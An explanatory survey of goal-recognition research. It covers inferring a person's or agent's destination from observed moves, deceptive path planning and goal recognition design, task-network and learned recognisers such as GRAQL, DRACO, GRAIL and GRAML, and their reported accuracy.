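| Map | Positions seen | Original formula | Wasted steps | Current position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | First half of the path | 32.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Rooms | Scattered along the path | 21.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
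| Game landscapes | First half of the path | 31.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Game landscapes | Scattered along the path | 19.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Counting wasted steps gave exactly the same probabilities as the original formula on these paths. Using only the current position always ranked the same goal first, although the probabilities usually differed. The position-only method saved little further time in these tests, but an observer can calculate its results before anyone enters the building. Airport security could mark the squares where a particular gate becomes the most likely destination, and start following people only when they reach one.

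Masters and Sardina also found that the original formula returned no answer in a maze with only one route to the goal, because a route that avoids the observations then has infinite cost. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the likelihood in that case is 1, which a more careful program could handle.

A more serious problem is that the observer loses information by ignoring the path. If someone walks to A, waits there and then comes back to (4, 2), the formula ranks the goals as if that person had come straight from the start. A guard who had watched the whole walk would probably have ruled out A.

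### The last deceptive point

An agent that knows how the observer infers destinations can choose a route that hides its own. In Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), a convoy carries an important passenger to one of five destinations, and an enemy will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The convoy wants a route on which some other destination looks at least as likely as the true one for as long as possible. The last deceptive point is the last place on the route where this is true. From the next step onwards, the true destination is always the most likely.

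The map limits how late this point can come. Let S be the start, T the true goal and F a false one, and let c be the shortest distance between two places. Every position closer to T than

r = [c(T, F) + c(S, T) − c(S, F)] / 2

makes T more likely than F. If there are several false goals, the smallest r applies.

On the open grid, a person bound for B has r = (6 + 14 − 8) / 2 = 6. They can walk east along row 0, turn north at A and keep the two goals tied until only six steps remain. This route takes 14 steps, the shortest possible, so the deception adds no steps. For a person bound for A, r = (6 + 8 − 14) / 2 = 0, and the walk stays ambiguous until they reach the door. A lies on a shortest route to B, so an observer using this formula with equal priors will not favour A at any position on the open grid until the person stops there.

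Masters and Sardina compared five kinds of route on 50 problems from game maps. They cut off each route at distance r from the goal, since no deception is possible after that, and checked it at several points before the cut.

| Kind of route | Average length | Deceptive halfway to the cut | Deceptive 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 216 | 40% | 22% |
| To a false goal, then to the true one | 375 | 100% | 100% |
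| Through a point at distance r | 245 | 76% | 62% |
| The same, but leaning towards the false goal | 246 | 72% | 68% |
| Cheapest route with no revealing step before the cut | 249 | 100% | 100% |

The last kind hid the destination completely while adding only about 15 per cent to the distance. It took about 7,000 times as long to calculate as the shortest route, though most of that work would disappear if the agent already had a map of the probabilities. The first row shows that even agents that weren't trying to deceive anyone left another goal at least as likely as the true one in 40 per cent of cases at the halfway check.

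All the deceived observers in this experiment were copies of Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser, and people might be harder to fool. Masters and Sardina point out that a person who sees the convoy drive past the false goal will immediately realise it is going elsewhere, but the program may keep favouring the false goal for some time. They also cite a pencil-and-paper study in which participants drew routes to conceal their destination, and the researchers found 38 recognisable strategies.

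### Observers who expect to be deceived

Cost formulas, like the AHMM, treat a misleading detour as evidence that the person is going somewhere else. Meneguzzi and Pereira use the term "obstructed recognition" for cases where the agent deliberately interferes with recognition. They warn that many leading algorithms are vulnerable to misdirection because they assume that the agent is ignoring the observer.

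An observer can use Bayes' rule to allow for deception, but needs to know how common it is. Suppose that people are equally likely to be leaving by the front door or the car park, and that everyone bound for the front door walks straight towards it. If nobody bound for the car park starts out towards the front door, anyone who does must be leaving that way. If a quarter of those bound for the car park start out towards the front door as a trick, a person seen doing so has an 80 per cent probability of leaving by the front door. If they all do, the probability stays at 50 per cent. The observer can't tell from the trajectory which of these situations they are in.

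Past encounters might help an observer infer a hidden destination, if the observer finds out afterwards where each person went. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* tested this on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network already trained on honest routes. On each trip, it saw between 40 and 60 per cent of the path and guessed the goal. It then learned from the full path and the true goal.

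A fixed method of keeping the goal ambiguous worked well at first, because the network had encountered few deceptive routes. Its advantage faded over 400 trips as the network learned to associate the same misleading openings with the true goal. An agent that changed its behaviour after every trip also fell behind, because each change responded to the observer's previous version. The researchers' own planner did better by also adjusting the starting point for its later changes every two trips, to anticipate what the observer would learn next. It kept the probability of the true goal lowest throughout, though its routes were slightly longer.

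In a further test, pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, though the rate rose more slowly for agents using the new planner. This result probably still overstates how well the planner would work in practice, because the agent received the observer's full list of probabilities after each trip, whereas the driver of a cash van would rarely learn what robbers had predicted.

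Many new systems still assume a simpler opponent. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, from May 2026, extends deception to several agents that plan a short way ahead, move and replan. Its observer is passive and expects everyone to take an optimal path. On the observer's side, *WoRD* assumes the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching.

### Walls that separate the routes

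An observer who controls the building can also deal with ambiguity by changing the layout so that people reveal their goals sooner, as Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed in *Goal Recognition Design*. They measure a layout by its worst-case distinctiveness, the greatest number of steps that someone on a shortest route can take before only one goal fits.

Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport hall with one entrance and separate gates for domestic and international flights. Passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single well-placed barrier reduces it to zero without making either gate further away. They require that distances to the goals not increase, and among layouts that do equally well they choose the one with the fewest changes.

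On the open grid, the worst-case distinctiveness is 8, because shortest routes to A and B can share all eight steps along row 0. Suppose a wall is built directly above row 0, with its only gap at x = 0. People bound for B must then go north at once, while people bound for A must go east. The shared stretch falls from eight steps to none, but the shortest routes still take 8 steps to A and 14 to B.

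To find the longest shared stretch, Keren and colleagues use a planner that moves two imaginary agents, one toward each goal, and gives them a small discount for each step they take together. On the open grid, the discount must be less than one eighth of a step. Eight shared steps then save less than one step, so neither agent gains by leaving its shortest route to stay with the other. The joint plan with the fewest steps, after the discount, keeps them together for as long as their shortest routes allow. With more than two goals, the planner does this for each pair.

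The computer needs to consider barriers only on moves along the two complete routes that this plan found, including the parts after they separate. Blocking any other move would leave both routes open, so the longest shared stretch would stay the same. Given 30 minutes per problem, a search using this shortcut completed 95 per cent of the grid-navigation tests, compared with 9 per cent for an exhaustive search. But it found barriers that helped without making anybody walk further in only 21 per cent of them, with an average improvement of about three and a half steps.

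These guarantees apply only to people who take shortest routes. On the walled grid, one step east wastes two steps for someone going to B. The weight exp(−wasted steps) gives A a probability of 88 per cent, while exp(−wasted steps / 4), which penalises waste less, gives it 62 per cent. An observer of less efficient people would want to see a few more steps.

With the wall, a deceiver bound for B can no longer hide without taking a longer route, because every step east now adds two steps, one out and one back. But those steps are also more convincing, because they now put A clearly ahead, when on the open grid they could at best produce a tie. Masters and Sardina noticed this side effect of recognition design, that a layout that makes honest people easier to read can let a dishonest one start misleading the observer earlier.

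### Designs for people, and where to put a monitor

People's routes differed from the shortest ones in the navigation games mentioned earlier, which were a step towards better designs. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the moves of 160 players. It correctly predicted 84 per cent of new players' moves, compared with 71 per cent for a model that assumed players took the shortest routes.

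They then altered 30 small grids, with up to 20 changes in each, and recruited another 200 people to walk through them. Some participants saw the original grids, and the rest saw grids altered by one of three design methods. On the grids designed with the learned model, people with different goals shared the fewest moves, and a program inferred their goals most accurately. The second finding is less impressive than the first, because the program used the same learned model to interpret the moves. Kasumba and colleagues limited the number of changes to each grid but did not require routes to stay the same length, so some of the clarity may have come from making people walk farther.

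*Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) gives the observer another way to intervene, by changing the rewards so that different kinds of agent behave differently. For example, an airport might offer a discount at a café near the international gates that would be worth a short detour only to people already going that way.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) considers an observer who can place one monitor and sees only what it detects. The busiest square may be a poor place for it, because people bound for either goal are likely to cross that square. A square on the route to only one goal is better. If the monitor there doesn't go off, that is also evidence, since a person going to that goal would probably have triggered it. On the walled grid, the obvious place is the gap. If everyone takes a shortest route, anyone who passes through the gap is going to B, and anyone who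 has left the start without passing through it is going to A.

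## Task networks with probabilities

A hierarchical task network describes how a person may break each task into smaller tasks, down to actions that need no further breakdown. It can represent an observer's knowledge that people who post letters first look for an envelope, which a route planner cannot do because it works only with single moves and final destinations. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) use hierarchical task networks to calculate a probability for each goal. They present their method as the first to combine planning, hierarchy and probability. The AHMM had already combined hierarchy and probability, but without a planner.

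### An errand as a task network

The table shows a constructed network with two office errands.

| Task | Ways to carry it out |
|---|---|
| Post a letter | Collect the pages from the printer and get an envelope, in either order, then go to the post tray |
| Get an envelope | Go to the stationery cupboard, or go to reception |
| Hand in a report | Collect the pages from the printer, then go to the manager's office |

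The three tasks in the left column are compound tasks. Going to the cupboard is a primitive task, or action, because the person can do it directly. A method is one permitted way of breaking up a compound task, so "get an envelope" has two methods. A method can require some subtasks to come before others. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, collecting pages from the printer requires pages to be there, and afterwards the person has them. A plan is valid only if the methods can produce it and every action is possible at its point in the plan.

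A task network can also describe movement. *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a transporter going from A to C. One method is to drive along a direct road. The other is to move to some place B and then drive from B to C. The second method contains another "move" task, so the two methods together cover routes of any length. A modeller could describe a building in the same way, with doorways instead of roads.

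### Recognition without probabilities

Höller and colleagues built a recogniser from task networks that returns one goal and a plan for it, without probabilities. They add a top-level task with one method for each candidate goal, so the planner has to choose a goal to break the task down. They also force the plan to include the observed actions, using markers much like Ramírez and Geffner's. A task network planner can use only actions that some method produces, so they add methods for the marked actions. An ordinary planner then needs only one run to give an answer, however many candidate goals there are.

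They tested the recogniser on two sets of computer-generated plans, neither of which contains trajectories. Their own Kitchen domain has 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which make more than 1,000 possible meals. Many meals begin the same way, and an observer who has seen someone cook a starter and a main dish can't tell whether a dessert will follow.

The other domain is emergency management. The University of Rochester's *Monroe Plan Corpus* contains 5,000 plans, which average 9.6 actions each and cover ten types of goal, such as ploughing a road. Some actions are journeys, such as driving a snowplough to a location, but the observer receives the action's name rather than a track of the movement.

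Höller and colleagues took 100 plans from each domain and revealed them one action at a time. Given ten minutes per problem, the planner solved 99 per cent of the Kitchen problems, with a median time of 3.7 seconds, and 84 per cent of the Monroe problems, with a median of 43 seconds. The recogniser did especially badly on one Monroe goal, providing temporary heat for a particular person. The plan brings electricity and heat to that person's location, so if two people are there, the plan doesn't show which of them the heat is for.

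A more general weakness comes from returning a single plan, usually one with a low cost. Suppose the lowest-cost plan for goal A has a cost of 5, but including the observed actions raises the minimum to 8. The lowest-cost plan for goal B has a cost of 9 and already includes them. A recogniser that looks for the lowest-cost explanation picks A, although someone pursuing A had a much easier option. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the two plans for each goal, as Ramírez and Geffner did without a hierarchy. With equal priors and a likelihood of exp(−extra cost), B has a probability of 95 per cent.

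### From a goal to the observations in three stages

To calculate likelihoods, Zhang and colleagues model how a person with goal g would produce the observations o:

P(o, π, N | g, s₀) = P(N | g) × P(π | N, s₀) × P(o | π).

Here s₀ is the initial state. N consists of the actions left once the person has broken down every compound task, and any rules about their order. The sequence π is the order in which the person carries out the actions.

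**Choosing methods.** The person picks a method m for each compound task X with probability

P(m | X) = exp(−β c(m)) / Σ exp(−β c(m′)),

where c(m) is the method's cost, such as its number of subtasks, and the sum runs over all the methods for X. This is the exponential choice rule from the maze experiments. The cupboard and reception each take one subtask, so each has a probability of one half. If people also had to sign for envelopes at reception, the cupboard's probability would rise to 0.73 with β at 1. P(N | g) is the product of the probabilities of all the methods used.

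**Choosing an order.** At each step, the person picks at random from the available actions, which are those whose preconditions hold and whose required predecessors are complete. If A_t is the set of available actions at step t, then

P(π | N, s₀) = Π 1 / |A_t|.

Someone posting a letter has two available actions at first and one at each later step, so each of the two possible orders of actions has a probability of one half. Goldman and colleagues' model of the space station operator used the same kind of random choice.

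**Producing observations.** The observer usually doesn't know how much of the plan the person has completed, so the model adds up the possibilities:

P(o | π) = Σₜ P(t actions done | π) × P(o | first t actions).

In the Kitchen tests, Zhang and colleagues treated every value of t from zero to the length of the plan as equally likely. If the observer sees every action, only one value of t fits. If the observer can miss actions, the model includes every way of matching the observed actions to the completed ones. For example, if the observer detects each action with probability 0.8, the probability of seeing only the first of two completed actions is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

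Suppose the two office errands are equally likely and the observer, who misses no actions, has seen only the person collecting pages from the printer. Someone posting a letter starts at the printer with probability 1/2 and has completed exactly one of the three actions with probability 1/4, so the likelihood is 1/8. Someone handing in a report always starts at the printer and has completed exactly one of the two actions with probability 1/3, so the likelihood is 1/3. The probability that the person is handing in a report is therefore 8/11, or about 73 per cent.

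Part of the report's lead comes from its shorter plan. The Sokoban study needed a prior that favored shorter plans, but here that preference follows from not knowing how far the person has got.

### Two plans in place of all of them

Adding up every possible plan is impractical. Höller and colleagues found a three-course meal whose actions can go in more than 2 × 10³⁷ orders. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two plans for each goal:

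P(o | g, s₀) ≈ P(o, π⁺, N⁺ | g, s₀) / P(π*, N* | g, s₀).

The numerator is the probability of the most probable plan that includes the observations, and the denominator is the probability of the most probable plan of any kind. The division is needed because some choices of method or order lead to dead ends, so the probabilities of the successful plans may not add up to one.

This approximation can discard evidence. For the letter, the top line is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 and the bottom line is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which gives a likelihood of 1/4 instead of 1/8. The 1/2 probability of starting at the printer appears in both lines and cancels. The likelihood for the report is still 1/3, so the report's probability falls from 73 to 57 per cent. Ramírez and Geffner's formula had the same weakness on the open grid.

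An ordinary planner also returns the plan that minimizes some measure, such as length, and that plan isn't always the most probable. A short plan can be less probable than a longer one if it depends on many more choices between methods, because each choice lowers the plan's probability.

Running the planner twice for every goal would take more than 2,000 runs in the Kitchen domain. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the planner with the observations, remove the goal it selects and run it again, until they have five goals or the planner runs out of time. They then find the optimal unrestricted plan for each of these goals, for at most ten runs in total. They use Bayes' rule to compute the goals' probabilities from the likelihoods and priors, and assign zero probability to every other goal.

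### Accuracy on meals and emergencies

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with Höller and colleagues' recogniser. They also tested a simpler version that replaces the three stages with the difference in cost between the two plans. The table gives the percentage of Kitchen problems in which each method found the right meal when the observer missed no actions.

| Share of the plan observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
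|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recogniser, only answer | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| Cost difference, first choice | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.3 |
| Three stages, first choice | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Three stages, in the top three | 19.8 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 96.3 |
| In the list of five | 22.3 | 72.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

Early in the plan, the three-stage model's first choice was right more often than the earlier recogniser's answer, but from 60 per cent onwards it was right less often. The paper emphasises the much higher figures for the model's top three choices, but that comparison allows the model three guesses and the earlier recogniser only one. A ranked list is still useful to an assistant that can prepare for several possibilities, and the earlier recogniser doesn't provide one.

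The cost-difference version did almost exactly as well as the earlier recogniser. Since comparing each goal's two plans should correct the bias towards low-cost explanations, this bias probably had little effect on the first choice in these tests.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the three-stage model's later errors to the test plans, which they describe as optimal, whereas their model allows for less efficient behaviour. This may not be the whole explanation. Höller and colleagues say the Kitchen plans may not be optimal, because the planner they used doesn't guarantee it.

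When the researchers randomly removed 20 per cent of the actions, the three-stage model fell further behind the earlier recogniser. With 80 per cent of the plan revealed, the three-stage model's first choice was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the earlier recogniser.

The probabilities can be misleading early in a plan. With 20 per cent of a meal observed, the right goal was missing from the list of five in 78 per cent of problems, yet the five probabilities still added up to one. The paper doesn't report whether goals given a probability of, say, 70 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time, which an observer would need to know before relying on the probabilities.

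In the Monroe domain, the new method ranked the right goal in its top three 65 per cent of the time after a tenth of the plan and 90 per cent after a fifth. The earlier recogniser did so 30 and 65 per cent of the time. Both reached 100 per cent after three tenths. The researchers left out problems on which the earlier recogniser took more than 500 seconds, so these figures don't cover the hardest cases.

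### Actions that don't belong to the errand

Suppose the person at the printer next goes to the stationery cupboard. No method for handing in a report includes the cupboard, so Höller and colleagues' recogniser would rule out that goal, even if the person only wanted a pen. Zhang and colleagues let the planner insert extra actions into a plan. An inserted action is among the available actions when the person chooses an order, and it makes the plan longer.

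In the office example, the approximate likelihood of the report becomes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 and that of the letter stays at 1/4, so the report still has a probability of 20 per cent. The penalty depends on the length of the plan and how many other actions were available, not on how often people stop for a pen, so a common detour counts against a goal as much as a bizarre one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a goal keeps some probability whenever a plan with inserted actions can explain the observations, provided that the planner can insert actions and always finds a plan if one exists. They had no such planner, so they could only demonstrate how the earlier recogniser fails. When they added milk to a pan in the middle of a carbonara recipe, the recogniser inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they added spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation.

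In *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents*, Rabkina, Kantharaju and colleagues (2022) independently tested Höller and colleagues' recogniser on agents gathering food in the computer game Minecraft. The observations included movement, but only as named actions, such as moving to an animal or plant. They scored the results with F1, which combines missed goals and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The recogniser scored 1.00 on the agents' plans but 0.73 on their actual actions, partly because the agents sometimes picked up items by accident and skipped a step. The score fell to 0.46 when each action had a 25 per cent chance of being missing, and to 0.03 when each detail, such as the object of an action, had a 75 per cent chance of being replaced at random.

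The fall when actions are missing may partly reflect how Rabkina and colleagues set up the recogniser. They describe it as requiring an exact match with the start of a plan, but Höller and colleagues also provide a version that allows for gaps.

### Task networks and the AHMM

The modeller writes the hierarchy in both approaches. For the AHMM, the modeller must also set the probability of each choice by hand or learn it from recorded walks. A task network instead needs preconditions, effects and costs, which Zhang and colleagues' formulas turn into probabilities. Task networks therefore make it easier to add an errand that nobody has recorded, but harder to represent one employee's habits.

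Task networks represent order and memory much better than AHMM policies do. The remaining plan records progress, so the model won't predict another trip to the printer for someone who has already been there. One method with six unordered subtasks covers all 720 orders of six errands. A goal can also contain several top-level tasks whose steps interleave, as long as the combination is on the list of candidates. An AHMM policy relies on the current cell, which is a disadvantage for errands but lets the choice depend on the person's location. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the probability of choosing the cupboard over reception doesn't depend on location, even if reception is next to the printer.

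The AHMM takes noisy positions as input, while the task-network recogniser takes named actions, so another system must first decide whether a person near a doorway has gone through it. The task-network recogniser can allow for missed and extra actions, but it has no separate probability for mistaking one action for another. Höller and colleagues also assume that actions never fail. An AHMM policy, by contrast, covers every cell in its region, so it includes replanning, as Bui and colleagues point out. If a crowd pushes someone sideways, the person carries on from the new cell.

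The AHMM updates its belief with each sighting, whereas Zhang and colleagues' procedure plans again from the initial state with the whole list of observed actions. This took an average of 23.9 seconds per Kitchen problem on a laptop, compared with 5.1 seconds for the earlier recogniser. The camera system at Curtin processed about two sightings a second on much older computers. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 30 metres in 24 seconds, enough in many offices to get from the printer to the exit.

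## Agents that take habitual or inefficient routes

In a constructed example, the shortest way from an employee's desk to the canteen is ten steps along the east corridor, but on nine canteen trips in ten the employee turns north and goes round by the courtyard, which takes 14 steps. The north corridor is also the shortest way to the car park, and the employee always uses it to get there. Eighty per cent of the employee's walks are to the canteen and the rest are to the car park. The table shows what three observers would conclude on seeing the employee turn north.

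| How the observer judges the turn | Probability of the canteen |
|---|---|
| Weight of exp(−wasted steps) | 7% |
| Weight of exp(−wasted steps / 4) | 60% |
| Records of the employee's earlier walks | 78% |

The turn is almost worthless as evidence of the employee's goal, because the employee nearly always goes north. An observer who expects the shortest route treats the turn as strong evidence for the car park. The observer can reduce this error by assuming that people are more likely to waste steps, but that also weakens all the other evidence, as lowering β did in the maze model. A planner with limited lookahead is also the wrong model, because the employee has not made a mistake.

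A departure from habit can also help an observer infer a person's goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but the person prefers the one that starts north, through a park. If the person walks due east, an observer who considers only distances can't tell which destination is the goal. Suppose the person starts east on one shopping trip in 20 and on every trip to work. If the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 95 per cent chance that the person is going to work.

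The AHMM can represent habitual or inefficient routes because it does not assume that people take the best route. GRAIL (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning) learns such routes from recorded trajectories. It uses newer methods but does not have the AHMM's layers.

### Policies learned from rewards

GRAIL adapts an earlier kind of recogniser that gets its policies from reinforcement learning. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) trained a separate learner for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching that goal and nothing otherwise. After 500 practice runs, each learner had a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. Their recogniser, GRAQL, turns each table into a policy that favours high-value actions, then picks the goal whose policy is closest to the observed behaviour.

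This moves nearly all the computation to before the observation starts, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's method runs a planner twice per goal for each new set of observations. Nobody has to write out the preconditions and effects of actions, but the learners need an environment or simulator to train in.

Amado and colleagues reported F1 among their measures of success. For any one goal, precision is the share of the recogniser's guesses of that goal that are right, and recall is the share of trajectories to that goal that it identifies. F1 combines them:

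F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose ten people walk to the canteen, and the recogniser predicts the canteen 16 times but is right only eight times. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.62. A recogniser can't get a high F1 by predicting the same goal every time.

The tests covered block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and navigation on a grid, with four candidate goals per problem. With only 10 per cent of the steps visible, GRAQL's F1 was between 0.80 and 0.90 in the three domains, while Ramírez and Geffner's method scored 0.39 to 0.59. The researchers then made the agent take two wrong steps and return to an efficient route. GRAQL still did better on block stacking and the Tower of Hanoi, at least with its most noise-resistant way of comparing behaviour. On the grid, the test most like walking through a building, Ramírez and Geffner's method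 averaged 0.77 and the best version of GRAQL averaged 0.70.

Replacing the tables with neural networks lets the same approach handle continuous movement. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025) did this with a recogniser called DRACO in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*. They point out that the learned policies don't have to be optimal. The policy for a goal only has to resemble how the agent behaves when pursuing that goal more than how it behaves when pursuing any other.

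The employee walking to the canteen does not meet even this weaker condition. GRAQL's reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, so a well-trained learner takes the shorter east corridor. The employee starts north when walking to either destination, and the learned canteen policy resembles neither walk. More training would not help, because the learner practises reaching the canteen without any data on the employee's route.

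### Policies learned from demonstrations

GRAIL also has one policy per candidate goal, but it learns each from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an agent pursuing that goal. It does not assume that the agent behaved optimally, or even rationally. Goal recognisers were commonly trained on recorded plans before GRAIL, but *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* reports that such methods often assume optimal, or at least rational, behaviour.

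One way to train the policies is imitation learning, which copies behaviour directly. Elhadad and colleagues tried two forms. Behavioural cloning trains a network to give a high probability to the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the demonstrator's trajectories from the learner's, while the learner keeps changing its policy to make them harder to distinguish. Cloning needs only the recordings, but GAIL also needs a simulator in which the learner can practise.

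The other way is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the behaviour. Elhadad and colleagues used an adversarial version, AIRL, which learns a reward function and a policy together. For the employee, it might learn a reward for passing the courtyard. GRAIL then recognises goals using only the policy, not the reward function, which is the part of the model that comes closest to describing what the person likes.

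To recognise a goal, GRAIL compares each observed action a_t with the action that the goal's policy predicts in the same state s_t:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σₜ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖².

A goal's score is minus the average squared error of its policy's predictions over the T observed actions, and GRAIL picks the goal with the highest score. Suppose a robot arm moves 0.8 units right and 0.2 up. The policy for target A predicts one unit right, and the policy for target B predicts one unit up. The squared errors are 0.08 for A and 1.28 for B, so GRAIL picks A.

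These scores aren't probabilities, and they leave out how often the agent pursues each goal. They rank equally likely goals as Bayes' rule would if actions were normally distributed around each policy's prediction with the same spread. A small departure from a rigid habit therefore counts no more than the same departure from a loose one. DRACO's alternative measure, the Z-score, accounts for this by dividing by the spread of the policy's actions. Elhadad and colleagues chose squared error because it is fast and simple, and they leave calibrated probabilities to future work.

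### Results for four kinds of behaviour

Elhadad and colleagues ran the navigation tests on a grid of 7 by 7 free squares with one obstacle and up to six goals. They made ten trajectories per goal, seven for training and three for testing, and used GRAQL as the baseline. They also simulated a robot arm reaching for one of four targets, with 150 training trajectories per target and 50 for testing. In the arm tests, DRACO was the baseline and the recognisers received only 2 per cent of each movement.

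In the test of biased behaviour, a grid version of the park example, the agent always went north then east to one corner, and east then south to the other. All three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 with 20 to 40 per cent of the path observed. GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about as well as guessing.

This was an easy test for any method that had seen the demonstrations. The agent starts facing east, so its first action is a turn if it is going to one corner and a step forward if it is going to the other. Simply counting first actions would also have separated the goals. The result is good evidence that records of habits are valuable, but weaker evidence for any particular way of learning from them. Both habitual routes were as short as possible, and the experiments did not include a detour like the employee's 14-step one. GRAIL should handle such a detour too, because nothing in its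 scoring penalises length.

On the grid, the agent turned left and right unnecessarily before its actions, but its path across the squares stayed the same. The table gives the F1 scores for these trajectories and for efficient ones.

| Behaviour | Goals | Path seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Extra turns | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
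| Extra turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Extra turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Optimal | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Optimal | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With six goals and extra turns, every version of GRAIL beat the baseline by 0.1 to 0.3. With two goals, GAIL and AIRL did worse than the baseline.

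When the agent behaved optimally, taking the shortest path without extra turns, GRAIL and GRAQL scored about the same overall. Cloning had the highest score in most of the tests with extra turns but did worse than GRAQL in every shortest-path test. An observer would have to choose a version before knowing how the agent behaves, so the best score in each row overstates what one recogniser would achieve. With only three test trajectories per goal, many of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

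**Noisy optimal behaviour.** A trained controller moved the robot arm efficiently, and the researchers added random errors to its actions. GRAIL's F1 was up to 0.4 higher than DRACO's. Cloning did best across the noise levels, and AIRL did much worse.

In all these tests, GRAIL learned from recordings of the same kind of agent whose goals it later had to recognise, while GRAQL and DRACO learned from their own practice. The comparison is fair if the observer has such recordings, but it doesn't show how well GRAIL would recognise a new employee's goals after learning from somebody else's walks.

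### One example for a new goal

Adding a goal to GRAIL means collecting demonstrations and training another policy. On the grid, training alone took about 5 seconds with cloning, 60 with GAIL and 240 with AIRL, compared with 300 for GRAQL. It can take far longer in other settings, such as a simulated car park where DRACO took ten hours to learn five goals.

Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, set out the problem of recognising goals when the list keeps changing. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, offer a solution that learns a distance between trajectories instead of a policy for each goal. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, v. The similarity of two trajectories is then

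similarity = exp(−Σᵢ |v₁ᵢ − v₂ᵢ|).

GRAML trains a network on pairs of trajectories to give a similarity near 1 when both lead to the same goal and near 0 when they lead to different goals. When a new goal appears, the observer supplies one example trajectory, and the network needs no retraining. GRAML picks the goal whose example is most similar to the observed path. If the network maps the path to (0.2, 0.5) and the examples for two goals to (0.3, 0.4) and (1.0, 1.1), the similarities are 0.82 and 0.25, so GRAML picks the first goal.

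This saves a lot of time. In the car park, the version of GRAML that generates its own examples took 36 seconds to adapt to a new list of goals. If an expert supplies the examples, adaptation takes no computing time, though the expert still has to make them.

GRAML was usually a little less accurate than the slower methods in mazes. After the first half of the path, it identified the right goal 44 per cent of the time in the grid mazes, compared with 51 per cent for GRAQL. In mazes with continuous movement, it scored 63 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for DRACO. In the car park, GRAML was right 89 per cent of the time after the full path, compared with 71 per cent for a version of DRACO that uses a single policy for all goals. Accuracy fell as the number of candidate goals rose. Shamir and Mirsky also warn that the network may fail in areas that its training trajectories did not cover.

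GRAML may also be a poor way to capture habits. Its training brings different routes to the same goal closer together, which helps when an agent takes an unfamiliar route. But in the park example, the choice between two routes to the shop is the evidence. A single example also can't show whether the employee takes the courtyard route on nine trips in ten or took it only once.

### What one flat policy per goal leaves out

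GRAIL needs labelled demonstrations for every goal, including places that people seldom visit. With seven walks per goal, a building with 14 exits needs 98 walks. If all of them cross the same hall, GRAIL learns the crossing separately for each exit, from seven walks each time. An AHMM can pool all the crossings that lead to the same door. GRAIL also assumes that the person's goal is on the list and that the environment stays the same, so locking a door would make some of its policies outdated.

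Each GRAIL policy is flat, with no levels between the goal and the individual action. The recogniser therefore performs goal recognition but not plan recognition. For example, it can infer that a person is going to the canteen, but not that they are currently crossing the courtyard as a step on the way there. Like AHMM policies, GRAIL policies don't take earlier stops into account unless the state records them.

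*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) replaces the separate policy for each goal with one network that takes the candidate goal and team as inputs. The method scores how well each combination of team and goal explains the agents' actions. In a block-stacking test with 7,154,784 combinations, the search built only ten complete ones at the final step and found the same top ten as an exhaustive search. The shared policy is flat, and it comes from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't record an agent's habits.

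### Whether recent recognisers learn the layers

In 2004, Osentoski and colleagues learned layered policies for recognition by training abstract hidden Markov models (AHMMs) on recorded walks. No recogniser from 2025 or 2026 appears to learn such policies with the newer methods, although several projects have some of the necessary components.

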